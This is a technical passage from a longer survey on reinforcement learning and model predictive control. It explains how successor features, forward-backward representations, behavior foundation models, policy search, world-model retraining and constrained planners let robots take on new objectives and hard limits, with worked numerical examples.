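Here $\phi$ is a list of *features*, quantities that the agent can measure at each step, and $w$ is a list of weights that give the worth of one unit of each. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum that defines the value of a policy $\pi$:

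$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_t \cdot w\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_t\Big] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted sum of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. They depend on the dynamics and the policy but not on $w$. They satisfy a Bellman equation with $\phi$ in place of the reward, so an agent can learn them with the same methods as an ordinary value function.

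Suppose the delivery robot has two stored policies and two features, parcels delivered and energy used. Policy 1 is fast, and policy 2 uses little energy.

| | $\psi$ (parcels, energy) | Value at $w = (1, -0.1)$ | Value at $w = (1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | (10, 8) | 9.2 | 2 |
| Policy 2 | (6, 2) | 5.8 | 4 |

The fast policy is better when the penalty for using a unit of energy is less than two-thirds of the reward for delivering a parcel. Above that threshold, the frugal policy is better. Working this out takes a few multiplications and no training.

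Now the firm asks the robot to avoid the east room of the depot. No $w$ can express this, because neither feature records where the robot is. Two policies that deliver the same parcels with the same energy get the same value under every $w$, even if only one crosses the east room. A third feature that counts steps in the east room would help only if the engineers had included it when the robot learned $\psi$. Barreto and colleagues point out that the linear form can represent any reward exactly, since one of the features can be the reward itself, but this only helps with rewards the designers know beforehand.

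### Combining stored policies

Applying new weights to an old policy's successor features gives the correct value of that policy under the new reward, but this may be well below the best achievable value. In the corridor with two exits, suppose one feature marks leaving by the left exit and the other marks leaving by the right. The change of reward then takes $w$ from (4, 2) to (1, 2). From cell 4, the old policy reaches the left exit in four steps, so its $\psi$ is (0.729, 0) and its value falls from 2.92 to 0.73, which is what a rollout would give. The right exit is worth 1.18 from there, but the old policy's successor features don't lead the agent to it. If the agent picks the best first step and assumes it will follow the old policy afterwards, its choice changes only at cell 8, because the old policy already goes right from cell 9. It still goes left from cells 2 to 7, where going right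 would be better.

The remedy of Barreto and colleagues is to store several policies and compare them at every step. *Generalized policy improvement* chooses

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \, \max_i \, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w.$$

Suppose the agent also stores a policy that always goes right. That policy's $\psi$ at cell 4 is (0, 0.590), which is worth 1.18 under the new weights, and the agent now chooses correctly from every cell. With exact successor features, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state, and it can outperform all of them by following different policies in different states.

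Barreto and colleagues also limit how far the combined policy can fall short of the best one. If each stored policy $\pi_j$ is optimal for some weights $w_j$, and the estimated values are off by at most $\epsilon$, the loss under new weights $w$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. The agent should therefore do well if it has already solved a task with similar weights. Like the bound for stale terminal values, this one is very loose. Always going right is optimal for weights (0, 2), which are a distance of 1 from the new ones, so the bound in the corridor is 20. The true loss is zero.

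In one experiment, an agent collected objects in four rooms while the reward for each kind of object changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average reward of a method that reused old policies without them. That method earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. All three kept learning throughout, so the differences reflect faster learning as well as the immediate effect of new weights. In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained on four targets and also improved at reaching eight it had never trained on. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already allowed for the new tasks.

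The designer must still decide which policies to store. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, prove that the combined policy is optimal for every $w$ if the stored set contains a best policy for each possible $w$. They build such a set by training each new policy at weights where the best stored policy changes. In the parcel example, this change happens at the two-thirds price, where policies 1 and 2 tie and a compromise might beat both. In a small submarine game, three stored policies were enough for generalized policy improvement to recover all the others in the set.

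### One policy for every set of weights

Storing a separate $\psi$ for each policy becomes impractical with many features. *Universal successor features* use one network that takes $w$ as an input and predicts the successor features of the best policy for those weights. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, note that this avoids searching through stored policies but leaves open how to choose the features. Engineers often train the features separately, so they may not suit the rewards users will want.

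HILP, the trained policy from the evasion test, builds its rewards from its latent space, in which distance stands for travel time. If $\phi$ is its encoder, each direction $z$ in this space defines a reward,

$$r_z(s,s') = (\phi(s') - \phi(s)) \cdot z,$$

which is positive when a step moves the agent in that direction. HILP trains a policy for all directions at once. For a new reward, the user finds the $z$ whose $r_z$ fits it best on recorded steps. That explains why HILP could switch from approaching to fleeing: reversing $z$ reverses the reward. A reward that has little to do with movement through this space, such as one for quietness, may have no good fit.

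### Forward-backward representations

A more general approach is to record how much time a policy will spend in every state, instead of choosing features. The *successor measure* of a policy gives the discounted time that it spends in a set of states $X$:

$$M^\pi(s,a,X) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t \in X \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a, \pi).$$

In the corridor, an agent that walks left from cell 4 has a measure of 1 at cell 4, 0.9 at cell 3, 0.81 at cell 2 and 0.729 at cell 1. Multiplying each number by the reward in its cell and adding the results gives the policy's value under any reward. With a reward of 1 for leaving from cell 1 and a new penalty of 0.5 for each step spent in cell 3, the value is $0.729 - 0.45 = 0.279$.

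A robot has far too many states and possible policies to store all these numbers. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, compress them with two networks. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ summarizes where the agent will go from $s$, and the backward network $B(s')$ summarizes how to get to $s'$. Each produces a list of $d$ numbers, and training makes their product match the successor measure:

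$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s') \, \rho(s').$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data, and $z$, also a list of $d$ numbers, identifies a task and the policy for it:

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z) \cdot z.$$

Training uses no rewards. It takes recorded steps, draws values of $z$ at random, and adjusts the networks until the visits they predict from one state agree with those they predict from the next. When a user supplies a reward, the system averages over stored states to get

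$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}[\, r(s) B(s) \,]$$

and follows $\pi_z$.

If the factorization is exact, this policy is optimal. The value of $\pi_z$ under $r$ is the successor measure times the reward, summed over states, which is $F(s,a,z) \cdot \mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s')B(s')]$, or $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$. By definition, $\pi_z$ takes the action that maximizes this quantity, so it always takes the best action according to its own value function, which is Bellman's condition for an optimal policy.

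The designers can also make $B$ depend on only part of the state. In a version of Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier used only the character's position, so the reward could be any function of that position. Designers could tell a robot trained this way to avoid the east room by setting a negative reward there, but they still could not tell it to be quiet, because a reward that depends only on position cannot penalize noise.

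### What the approximation costs

Optimality for every reward is guaranteed only if the representation is exact. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs a dimension $d$ at least as large as the number of state-action pairs. That number is 40,000 for a map with 10,000 positions and four moves, and infinite for continuous states. With a smaller $d$, some rewards give arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal value.

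Touati and Ollivier prove a more reassuring bound for imperfect networks. If the factorization has an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ from every starting point, the policy loses at most $3\varepsilon \lVert r \rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, where $\lVert r \rVert_\infty$ is the largest reward. The two results are compatible because this bound grows with $\varepsilon$ and the size of the reward, and a small $d$ can make $\varepsilon$ large.

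Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation. The agent kept its long-range behavior but blurred rewards locally, so a robot might find the right street but not stop at exactly the right doorstep. The robot also ignores, without warning, any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with $B$. Increasing $d$ isn't a complete solution. In a grid of 104 cells, Di Ventura and colleagues found that a larger $d$ reduced the error from compressing the successor measure but increased the error in learning the networks.

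Training is also difficult because $F$ and the policies depend on each other. Because of this circularity, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach could not show that training converges to the right answer. Their alternative, *one-step FB*, learns the successor measure of only the policy that produced the data, then improves that policy once for each new reward. It scored 24% higher than the original method on average across ten simulated domains. But Di Ventura and colleagues note that one step of improvement does not guarantee an optimal policy. In the corridor, one step corrected the old policy only at cell 8. Data from varied behavior should make this problem less severe.

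Poor data coverage does more damage. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues found in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that trained forward-backward networks often predicted negative visiting times, which are impossible. They attribute this partly to the networks overestimating the values of actions absent from the data. Their method, BREEZE, estimates values only from recorded actions, keeps the policy close to those actions, and uses more expressive networks. The table shows average returns on three simulated robots, with data from one exploration method.

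| Robot | Forward-backward, all data | BREEZE, all data | Forward-backward, 100,000 steps | BREEZE, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 661 | 693 | 264 | 525 |
| Four-legged robot | 671 | 725 | 176 | 474 |
| Robot arm | 32 | 84 | 7 | 36 |

BREEZE's advantage is modest on the walking robots with all the data and large with little data, though its own scores also drop a good deal when data is scarce. With all the data, HILP beat it in three of the 12 combinations of robot and exploration method. These comparisons use the best scores reached during training, so an engineer who can't test many saved versions of the network should expect lower scores. BREEZE also needs more computation because it generates actions with a diffusion model, which refines random noise in several passes.

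The choice of training tasks matters too. Touati and Ollivier draw $z$ from a fixed random distribution but suggest a narrower one if designers know what kinds of reward to expect. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) also addresses task sampling.

### A humanoid robot that takes new rewards

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a *behavior foundation model* as one that gives an agent near-optimal policies for any reward with little or no further computation. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a model for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints. They used forward-backward representations in a simulator, varied the robot's masses and friction, and kept its movements close to 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long.

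A user can give the robot a pose to reach, a motion to follow or a reward. For a pose, $z$ is $B$ evaluated at that pose. The rewards on the real robot specified walking speed, turning speed, and the height of the wrists or pelvis. Adding two rewards produced combined behavior, such as walking backward with raised arms. One network did all this without retraining, and the robot also recovered from kicks and from being pulled to the ground. The demonstrations show that the method works on hardware, but Li and colleagues report no success rates for the real robot.

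In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the deployable model with an idealized version that could observe the full state in a simulator with fixed physics. The deployable model was 2% worse at following motions, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at earning rewards. Part of the problem with rewards is that the system estimates $z$ from a random sample of stored states, so the same reward can produce different policies. For one of the two rewards they examined closely, a few of these policies performed very badly. An operator who changes the reward would do well to test the resulting $z$ in simulation first.

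The training recordings also limit what the robot can do, because training discouraged movements unlike any of them, even ones a reward may call for. Training applied limits that protect the hardware, such as keeping joints away from their stops, as penalties with a separate value function. These limits are part of the trained policy, and the operator can't set a new one at run time the way they can set a new reward.

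### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some objectives don't consist of a reward for each step. If a patrol robot has to spread its time evenly over a district, for example, the worth of visiting one street depends on how often the robot visits the others. Ordinary forward-backward training also tends to produce policies that always take the same action in the same state, which fail if the aim is to choose each of two actions half the time.

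*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) trains policies with varying amounts of randomness. The direction of $z$ still specifies a reward, while its length controls the randomness. Actions are completely random when $z$ is zero and nearly deterministic when $z$ is at its longest. The objective can be any smooth function of the successor measure. There is usually no formula for the best $z$, so the system samples 1,024 values of $z$, predicts which states each resulting policy would visit, and keeps the $z$ that scores best on the objective.

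In a simple test world, this raised the average score over seven kinds of objective from 0.68 to 0.89. Both methods in this comparison used an extra generative network to predict the visited states. They tied at 0.99 on ordinary rewards. The score rose from 0.37 to 0.90 when the objective was to explore evenly, and from 0.00 to 0.65 when the objective included a constraint. The constraint result is weak evidence because its uncertainty is ±0.52 over three training runs. The agent in this world makes a single move and then stays where it is. Bagatella and colleagues also tested simulated walking robots, and the method did better there at exploration and imitation, but those tests included no constraints.

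### Compared with replanning

| | Replanning with a world model | Successor features with stored policies | Forward-backward representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in advance | Dynamics | $\psi$ for each policy | $F$, $B$ and a policy for every $z$ |
| Work for a new objective | Write the new cost | Choose or fit $w$ | Average $r(s)B(s)$ over stored states |
| Work at each decision | Often thousands of predicted trajectories | One product per policy and action | One pass through a network |
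| Range of objectives | Any cost computable from the predictions | Weighted sums of the chosen features | Any reward in theory, a $d$-number summary in practice |
| Hard constraints | Yes, up to the horizon | No, penalties only | No, penalties only |

These value functions remove much of the planner's advantage when the new objective is a reward they can represent. A forward-backward policy can then change its behavior almost at once, without search, which suits a humanoid that has to react within a fiftieth of a second. Replanning is better for objectives that the compressed representation captures poorly or not at all, and for behavior that no stored policy contains. Di Ventura and colleagues exclude planning from their definition of zero-shot learning because it creates new behavior instead of retrieving what the network has already encoded.

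The difference is greatest for hard constraints. To reach a goal $g$ while avoiding forbidden states $b_1, \dots, b_k$, Touati and Ollivier set

$$z = B(g) - \lambda \sum_i B(b_i).$$

This is a penalty, so the operator has to guess its weight $\lambda$. Even a very large $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee that the forbidden states will be avoided, because $B$ may not distinguish them from their neighbors. A planner can instead reject every plan that enters a forbidden state, as long as its model predicts the entry.

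Li and colleagues combined the two approaches by searching over $z$ instead of over joint commands. When they attached a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso, the original $z$ for standing on one leg led to a collision within five seconds. They used CEM to find a better $z$, with an added reward for keeping the right foot off the ground, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. For a leap on a surface with altered friction, they optimized a sequence of $z$ values with 2,048 samples per round and reduced the tracking error by about 29%. Every candidate in this search is a policy that already controls the whole body, unlike the random commands that failed to make Byravan and colleagues' humanoid walk. However, both tests mainly changed the dynamics, so they don't measure how well the search copes with a new objective. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement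 Learning* (2026) cites other work that combines successor representations with generative models and planning.

The planner could also use $\max_a F(x_H,a,z) \cdot z$ as its terminal value. A new reward would then change the score of the planned steps and, through a new $z$, the value of everything after them. The planner should handle the nearby details that $B$ blurs, while the discount $\gamma^H$ should shrink the errors in the distant values. None of these studies tests such a planner after an objective swap. It would also need some constraints both as a hard limit on the plan and as a penalty in $z$, so that the distant values don't draw the robot toward a banned footbridge.

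## How quickly can a trained policy be changed to a new objective?

A forward-backward policy can follow a new reward almost immediately because its training already covered many possible rewards. Other trained policies may need only a changed input, or as much as months of practice. The table lists the main options from quickest to slowest at run time.

| Method | Prepared in advance | Work after the objective changes |
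|---|---|---|
| Conditioned policy | One policy trained on many objectives | Change an input |
| Meta-learning | A policy trained to adapt to tasks of a certain kind | A few trials |
| Search among learned policies | A policy for every task vector $z$ | Computation on stored data, or tens of trials |
| Retraining in a world model | A model that can predict the new reward | Minutes of computation or more |
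| Retraining in the real environment | At most an old policy or model | Tens to tens of thousands of trials |

### Telling the policy its objective

A goal-conditioned policy takes only the goal as an extra input. A *conditioned policy* can take any description of the objective that its designers choose. For the delivery robot, this could be a destination, a weight for battery use and a speed limit. In each training run, the designers draw these values at random, feed them to the network and compute the reward from them. Later, an operator can change any of them without more training.

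As with value functions that take a goal as an input, the designers fix the range of limits before training, so a robot trained with speed limits of 0.5 to 1.5 m/s may not obey a limit of 0.3 m/s. A limit given as an input is also not a hard constraint. The network has learned to stay below the limit because training penalized it for going over, but nothing checks its actions against the limit at run time.

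Each extra input also gives a single network more to learn. For example, five inputs with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations. Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2025) report in *PWM* that a single policy for many simulated robot tasks performed poorly, so they trained a separate policy for each task.

### Learning to adapt

*Meta-learning* trains an agent on many tasks so that it can pick up a further one from little experience. In the gradient-based form, training looks for starting weights $\theta$ that a small update can turn into a good policy for any of the training tasks. If $J_i(\theta)$ is the expected reward on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is a step size, training maximizes

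$$\sum_i J_i\big(\theta + \alpha \nabla J_i(\theta)\big).$$

For a new task, the agent makes some trial runs, uses them to estimate the gradient, and updates its weights in the same way.

In the memory-based form, the weights stay fixed after training. The network receives its previous action and reward as inputs and keeps its internal memory from one trial to the next. During training, it learns to identify the task in the early trials and perform it well in the later ones.

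Both forms usually have to infer the reward from trials. Suppose a memory-based agent has trained in many versions of the two-exit corridor, each with different rewards. In a new version where the left exit pays 1 and the right exit pays 2, it may have to try both exits before it knows which is better. An operator can give a planner the two rewards directly, and the planner will choose correctly on the first trial.

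Adaptation also depends on the range of training tasks. If the left exit gave more reward in every training version, the agent had no incentive to learn to try the right one. Similarly, a delivery robot whose training tasks differed only in the address may not learn quickly to be quiet. With gradient-based meta-learning, a task unlike the training tasks may need many more updates, making the method little better than ordinary fine-tuning.

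### Searching among learned policies

The formula that turns a reward into a task vector $z$ doesn't always pick the best policy that a forward-backward network contains. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) used the formula's $z$ as a starting point and searched for a better one by trial and error. The search adjusts a few hundred numbers and leaves the policy's millions of weights unchanged. They tested it with four pretrained models on 64 simulated tasks, 45 of them for a humanoid.

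Sikchi and colleagues' most reliable method, LoLA, draws several vectors near the current $z$ and runs the policy with each one from the same state for 100 or 250 steps. It then moves $z$ toward the vectors that led to higher reward than the others. After 20 episodes, performance rose by about 10% on the simpler robots and 40% on the humanoid. Across all their methods and models, they report gains of 10–40% within a few tens of episodes.

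Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the policy's weights, made performance worse at first. On the humanoid, the policy lost its skills within a few updates and didn't recover quickly. This method trains a new value function on the robot's latest experience, and updates based on its early, poor estimates make the policy worse. A real robot might fall repeatedly during this phase.

LoLA avoided the initial drop in performance, but it has to reset the robot to arbitrary states so that different vectors can start from the same place. Such resets are easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a pavement. ReLA, the alternative, needs no resets. It keeps the pretrained value estimate and trains a small network to predict the value of the part of the reward that the model's features don't capture. ReLA also improved performance substantially, though in one of the simpler environments performance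 dropped at first.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the policy without any new trials. Its method, ZOL, uses the forward and backward networks to estimate how much more often each candidate policy would visit a recorded state and action than the recorded behavior did. It weights the recorded rewards by that ratio to estimate the policy's return, then adjusts $z$ to raise the estimate. On 16 simulated tasks, ZOL raised the average return from 592.5 to 627.2, compared with 616.9 for LoLA, which used new trials. On a harder set of mazes and manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose only from 45% to 47%. The estimate also becomes unreliable when the new task requires behavior outside the recorded data.

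### Retraining inside a world model

If none of the stored policies is good enough, an agent with a world model can train a new policy on the model's predictions, as Tamassia and colleagues did for distant goals. This mainly takes computing time.

Georgiev and colleagues trained a world model on recordings from up to 80 tasks, then trained a policy for each task by calculating how small changes to the policy's weights would change the predicted reward. Each policy took 9.3 minutes to train on one graphics processor. The policies earned up to 27% more reward than TD-MPC2, which used the same data and a nearly identical model but planned at every step.

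However, the recordings included all of the tasks and their rewards, so the 9.3 minutes is the time it takes to get a policy from a model already trained on the task. A reward that was not in the recordings would also need a formula or a new reward predictor.

They also found that the most accurate world model wasn't the best one for training policies. In a toy problem of throwing a ball at a wall, a smoother but less accurate model led to a much better throw, because gradient-based optimization got stuck when it used the more accurate model. A firm that wants to use one model for both planning and retraining may have to compromise between accuracy and smoothness.

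In *Model Predictive Control with Differentiable World Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026) update the policy before every action. From the current state, their agent predicts several trajectories under its policy, calculates how to change the policy's weights to increase the predicted reward, makes the change and then acts. These updates raised the average score on 18 walking and running datasets from 81.5 to 85.3, and on six maze datasets from 77.6 to 85.1.

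The reward stayed the same in these tests. The agent estimates the value of the end of each trajectory with a function learned for that reward, so these estimates would be out of date too if the objective changed. The agent also loses the policy's main advantage, because each decision now requires predictions and gradient calculations.

### Practice on a real robot

Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, studied how much a robot arm can improve with 20 practice trials. They first trained a version of TD-MPC on recordings from the arm, then let it practice variations of its tasks. For picking up an object among unfamiliar distractors, success rose from 22% to 56% after ten trials and 67% after 20. When they changed the color of the object instead, success stayed at 0%.

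Two precautions made such brief practice useful. The arm avoided plans on which several value functions disagreed, since disagreement suggests that a plan leads to unfamiliar situations. Half of each training batch also came from the new trials, so that the few new examples would influence training. On the original tasks, an arm that started without any recordings still had a success rate of 0% after 20 trials.

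These results are encouraging for small changes, but they don't measure what happens when the objective is replaced. The arm still had to reach, pick or move the same sort of thing. The agent was also a planner, so the results don't show how a trained policy would perform on its own.

### Rewriting a policy held as code

A policy can also be a program. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex read the source code of simulated environments and wrote programs to act in them. The programs beat policies trained without a world model on 15 of 16 tasks, usually after far less practice. In a game where the agent must find a key and open a door, Codex reached 80% success after 1,789 trial steps, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000.

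The rules in such a program are readable, unlike a network's weights. In a combat game, for example, one rule makes a unit retreat when an enemy comes within 2.8 map units. An engineer could increase that number to make the unit more cautious. But a new objective may affect many rules, and someone still has to work out which ones.

Zhang and colleagues also asked Codex to revise its programs once for changed environments, without any trials. On three new versions of a game with moving obstacles, the old program succeeded 84%, 15% and 19% of the time, and the revised ones always succeeded. On three new combat scenarios, where the old program couldn't run, the revisions won 94%, 14% and 0% of battles. When the units could see farther, one revision reduced the win rate from 98% to 71%. All these tests changed the environment or what the agent could observe, so how well a coding agent rewrites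 a program for a new goal remains to be measured. The programs were also weaker than trained networks at precise continuous control, such as running.

Revisions can do harm, so it makes sense to test each one before using it. In the robot system from *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), a programming agent changes the robot's code, never the weights of the underlying model, and keeps a new version only if it passes validation. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026), coding agents do their work before deployment. They develop a *goal compiler*, a fixed program that turns a description of a task in a survival game into policy code. A new task then needs no language model and no trials, but it must fit the compiler's task language, which allows up to eight stages in a set order.

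### Planning for an added reward

Often the operator wants to keep the old objective and add something to it. For this, *Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the trained policy and plans with it. The method needs a dynamics model and the probability that the policy gives to each action, but not the original reward.

The method assumes that the policy chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. The logarithm of an action's probability then indicates how good the action is for the old objective, including its effects far beyond the planner's horizon. The planner starts from the actions the policy would take, perturbs them as in ordinary MPPI, and scores each candidate by

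$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big( r_{\text{new}}(x_t,a_t) + \omega \log \pi(a_t \mid x_t) \big),$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ is the added reward and $\omega$ sets how much the old objective counts.

The last term biases the planner toward the old policy, much as a policy that proposes candidate plans does. If the delivery robot's policy takes the road with probability 0.9 and the towpath with probability 0.1, then with $\omega = 1$ the robot switches to the towpath once the added penalty on the road exceeds $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The bias is useful here because the old objective still applies and the planner doesn't have the reward function for it. Residual-MPPI is a poor choice for replacing an objective, because the bias would keep drawing the robot toward the old address.

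The most demanding test used GT Sophy 1.0, a trained agent that has beaten the best human players of the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. It often cuts across the grass, which would be dangerous in a real car. Wang and colleagues added a reward for staying on the course and compared the results over 30 laps.

| Driver | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off the course |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0 | 117.8 | 93.1 |
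| Residual-MPPI | 123.3 | 9.0 |
| Residual-MPPI, model fine-tuned on its own driving | 122.9 | 4.4 |
| Policy retrained for 80,000 laps | 130.0 | 0.9 |

Residual-MPPI used about 2,000 laps of data to train its dynamics model and another 100 to fine-tune it. At two minutes a lap, that is about three days of driving, compared with 111 days for the retrained policy. After training on 2,000 laps of data, the retrained policy still couldn't finish a lap. Once fully trained, it left the course least often but drove too cautiously. A planner that sampled around GT Sophy's actions but scored its samples only on the added reward also failed to complete a lap.

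On four simpler simulated robots, Residual-MPPI improved the combined reward without any retraining. On three, the gain was about 80% of what a policy achieved after 4 million steps of further training, and on the fourth it was 26%.

Residual-MPPI has no terminal value for the added reward, so its horizon must be long enough to include the consequences that matter. It also needs an accurate model and a good original policy, since a poor policy would distort the scoring. All the tests were in simulation. Staying on the course was rewarded but not enforced, so the car still left it occasionally.

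### When does retraining pay?

Suppose planning costs $c$ more per decision than running a trained policy, and retraining costs $R$ each time the objective changes. If both approaches perform equally well, retraining is cheaper once the new objective has lasted for more than

$$N = \frac{R}{c}$$

decisions.

With the 9.3 minutes from *PWM*, $R$ is 558 seconds of computing time. If planning takes the delivery robot 10 milliseconds longer per decision, $N$ is 55,800. At 30 decisions a second, the robot makes that many in 31 minutes. With the slower planner from the evasion test, which needed 67 milliseconds more per step than a trained policy, $N$ falls to about 8,300. These figures combine different systems and processors, so they indicate only the rough scale.

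If a fleet shares one policy, the time falls in proportion to the number of robots, so 31 minutes for one robot becomes 19 seconds for 100. But computing time may be the smallest part of $R$. If collecting data and testing the new policy cost as much as 1,000 hours of computing, a single robot would have to run for 139 days to justify that cost, and the fleet for about a day and a half. A planner also needs testing when its objective changes, so $R$ should include only the additional testing that the policy needs.

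Planning therefore suits objectives that change often or apply to few machines, such as a one-off job for a laboratory robot or a temporary street closure. It also suits slow processes, because a controller that acts once a minute has time to plan and the computation costs little. Retraining suits products that a firm sells by the million with the same objective, such as robot vacuum cleaners, especially if they have cheap processors. If a machine has to react faster than it can plan, the calculation doesn't apply and the machine needs some trained component. For changes that the designers can foresee, such as new addresses, a conditioned policy may be cheaper than either planning or retraining, because it is trained once for all of them.

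A firm can also use a planner while it retrains the policy in the background. In the example, the robot would use the planner during the 9.3 minutes of training and then switch to the new policy. Training would be worthwhile if the objective lasted more than about 40 minutes in total.

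## How is a new hard limit added to a plan, and when can it not be met?

Unlike a trained policy, a planner can check its planned actions against a limit. To impose a speed limit near the school, an operator adds one inequality, $0.3 - \text{speed} \ge 0$, to the constraints $h$ in the MPC problem. From the next decision on, the planner accepts only plans that satisfy this constraint at every step. The robot may still exceed the limit if the planner's predictions are wrong, or if it is already going too fast to slow down in time when the limit is added.

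### Searching under a limit

Solvers that use gradients can include a limit in the search. They calculate how each command affects both the objective and the distance to the limit, then improve the objective without crossing the limit. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) does this in a learned world model. The method replaces the dynamics, rewards and limits with linear approximations around the current plan, solves that easier problem, and repeats from the solution. It needs networks whose gradients change smoothly, and it finds only plans near the one it starts from.

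CEM and MPPI apply a limit only to candidates they have already drawn. With *rejection*, the planner discards every candidate it predicts will break the limit. Suppose a random candidate has a 90% chance of staying within the limit at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 25 steps, about 7% of candidates survive, or 86 out of 1,200. If the chance is 70%, only about one in 7,500 survives, so a batch of 1,200 will usually contain none. As Younger points out, no finite number of samples guarantees a valid plan, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

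The average of several candidate plans can break a limit that each of them meets. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it. The sampling planners in Younger's comparison check the average plan and, if it breaks the limit, use the best single candidate instead.

The alternative to rejection is a penalty, but the weight needed to keep the plan within the limit depends on the objective. Suppose a planner minimizes $(x-g)^2$ to bring $x$ close to a goal $g$, with a penalty of $w \max(0, x-1)$ for exceeding a limit of 1. Just above the limit, raising $x$ lowers $(x-g)^2$ at a rate of $2(g-1)$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $w$. The planner stops at the limit only if $w$ is at least $2(g-1)$. With the goal at 2, a weight of 3 is enough. If the operator moves the goal to 5, the weight must be at least 8, and a planner that still uses 3 settles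 at $x = 3.5$.

*BP-MPC* (2023) shows that, in general, a penalty's weight must exceed the largest *Lagrange multiplier* for the penalty to be reliable. The multiplier measures how fast the cost would fall if the limit were looser. Swapping the objective changes the multipliers, so it can make a reliable penalty unreliable. Using a very large weight to avoid this can do harm, as an example in *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* shows.

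Planners usually check limits only at the planned time steps, whatever the search method. *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration for Efficient Discretization of Optimal Control Problems* (2023) notes that the real trajectory can break a limit between two steps.

### Leaving room for prediction errors

Suppose a system follows

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k,$$

where $u$ is the command and $w$ is a disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction, and $x$ must never exceed 1. The planner can't predict $w$, so it plans as if $w$ were zero. The real state may then be 0.1 above the prediction after one step, 0.2 after two steps and $0.1k$ after $k$ steps. To be certain of respecting the real limit, the planner has to keep the predicted state at step $k$ at or below $1 - 0.1k$. Planning against stricter limits than the real ones is called *constraint tightening*.

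By step 10 the tightened limit is 0, and by step 25 it is −1.5. Sadraddini and Belta (2015) point out in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* that worst-case planning over a long horizon is usually too cautious and may leave no valid plan at all. The plan here is too cautious because it ignores the measurements that will arrive along the way.

The remedy is to build a correction into the plan. Let $z$ be the predicted state, $v$ the planned command and $e = x - z$ the error. At each step the controller applies $u = v - 0.5e$, which cancels half of the error it has just measured. Subtracting $z_{k+1} = z_k + v_k$ from the equation for $x$ gives

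$$e_{k+1} = 0.5\,e_k + w_k.$$

The error can never reach $0.1 \times (1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots) = 0.2$, so the tightened limit never falls below 0.8.

| Step | Tightened limit without feedback | Tightened limit with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.806 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.8002 |

The correction is half the error, so an error of 0.2 uses 0.1 of the available command. If commands can range from −0.15 to 0.15, the plan itself may use only −0.05 to 0.05.

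*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) shows that, without feedback, the margin stays bounded if errors shrink by themselves, grows steadily if they persist, as in the example, and may grow geometrically if they amplify. In the paper's drone model, an error can grow by 5% per step, and by the end of a 30-step plan the margins take up about 31% and 37% of two of the allowed ranges. An engineer who adds feedback still has to show that it makes the errors shrink.

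### Tubes and chance constraints

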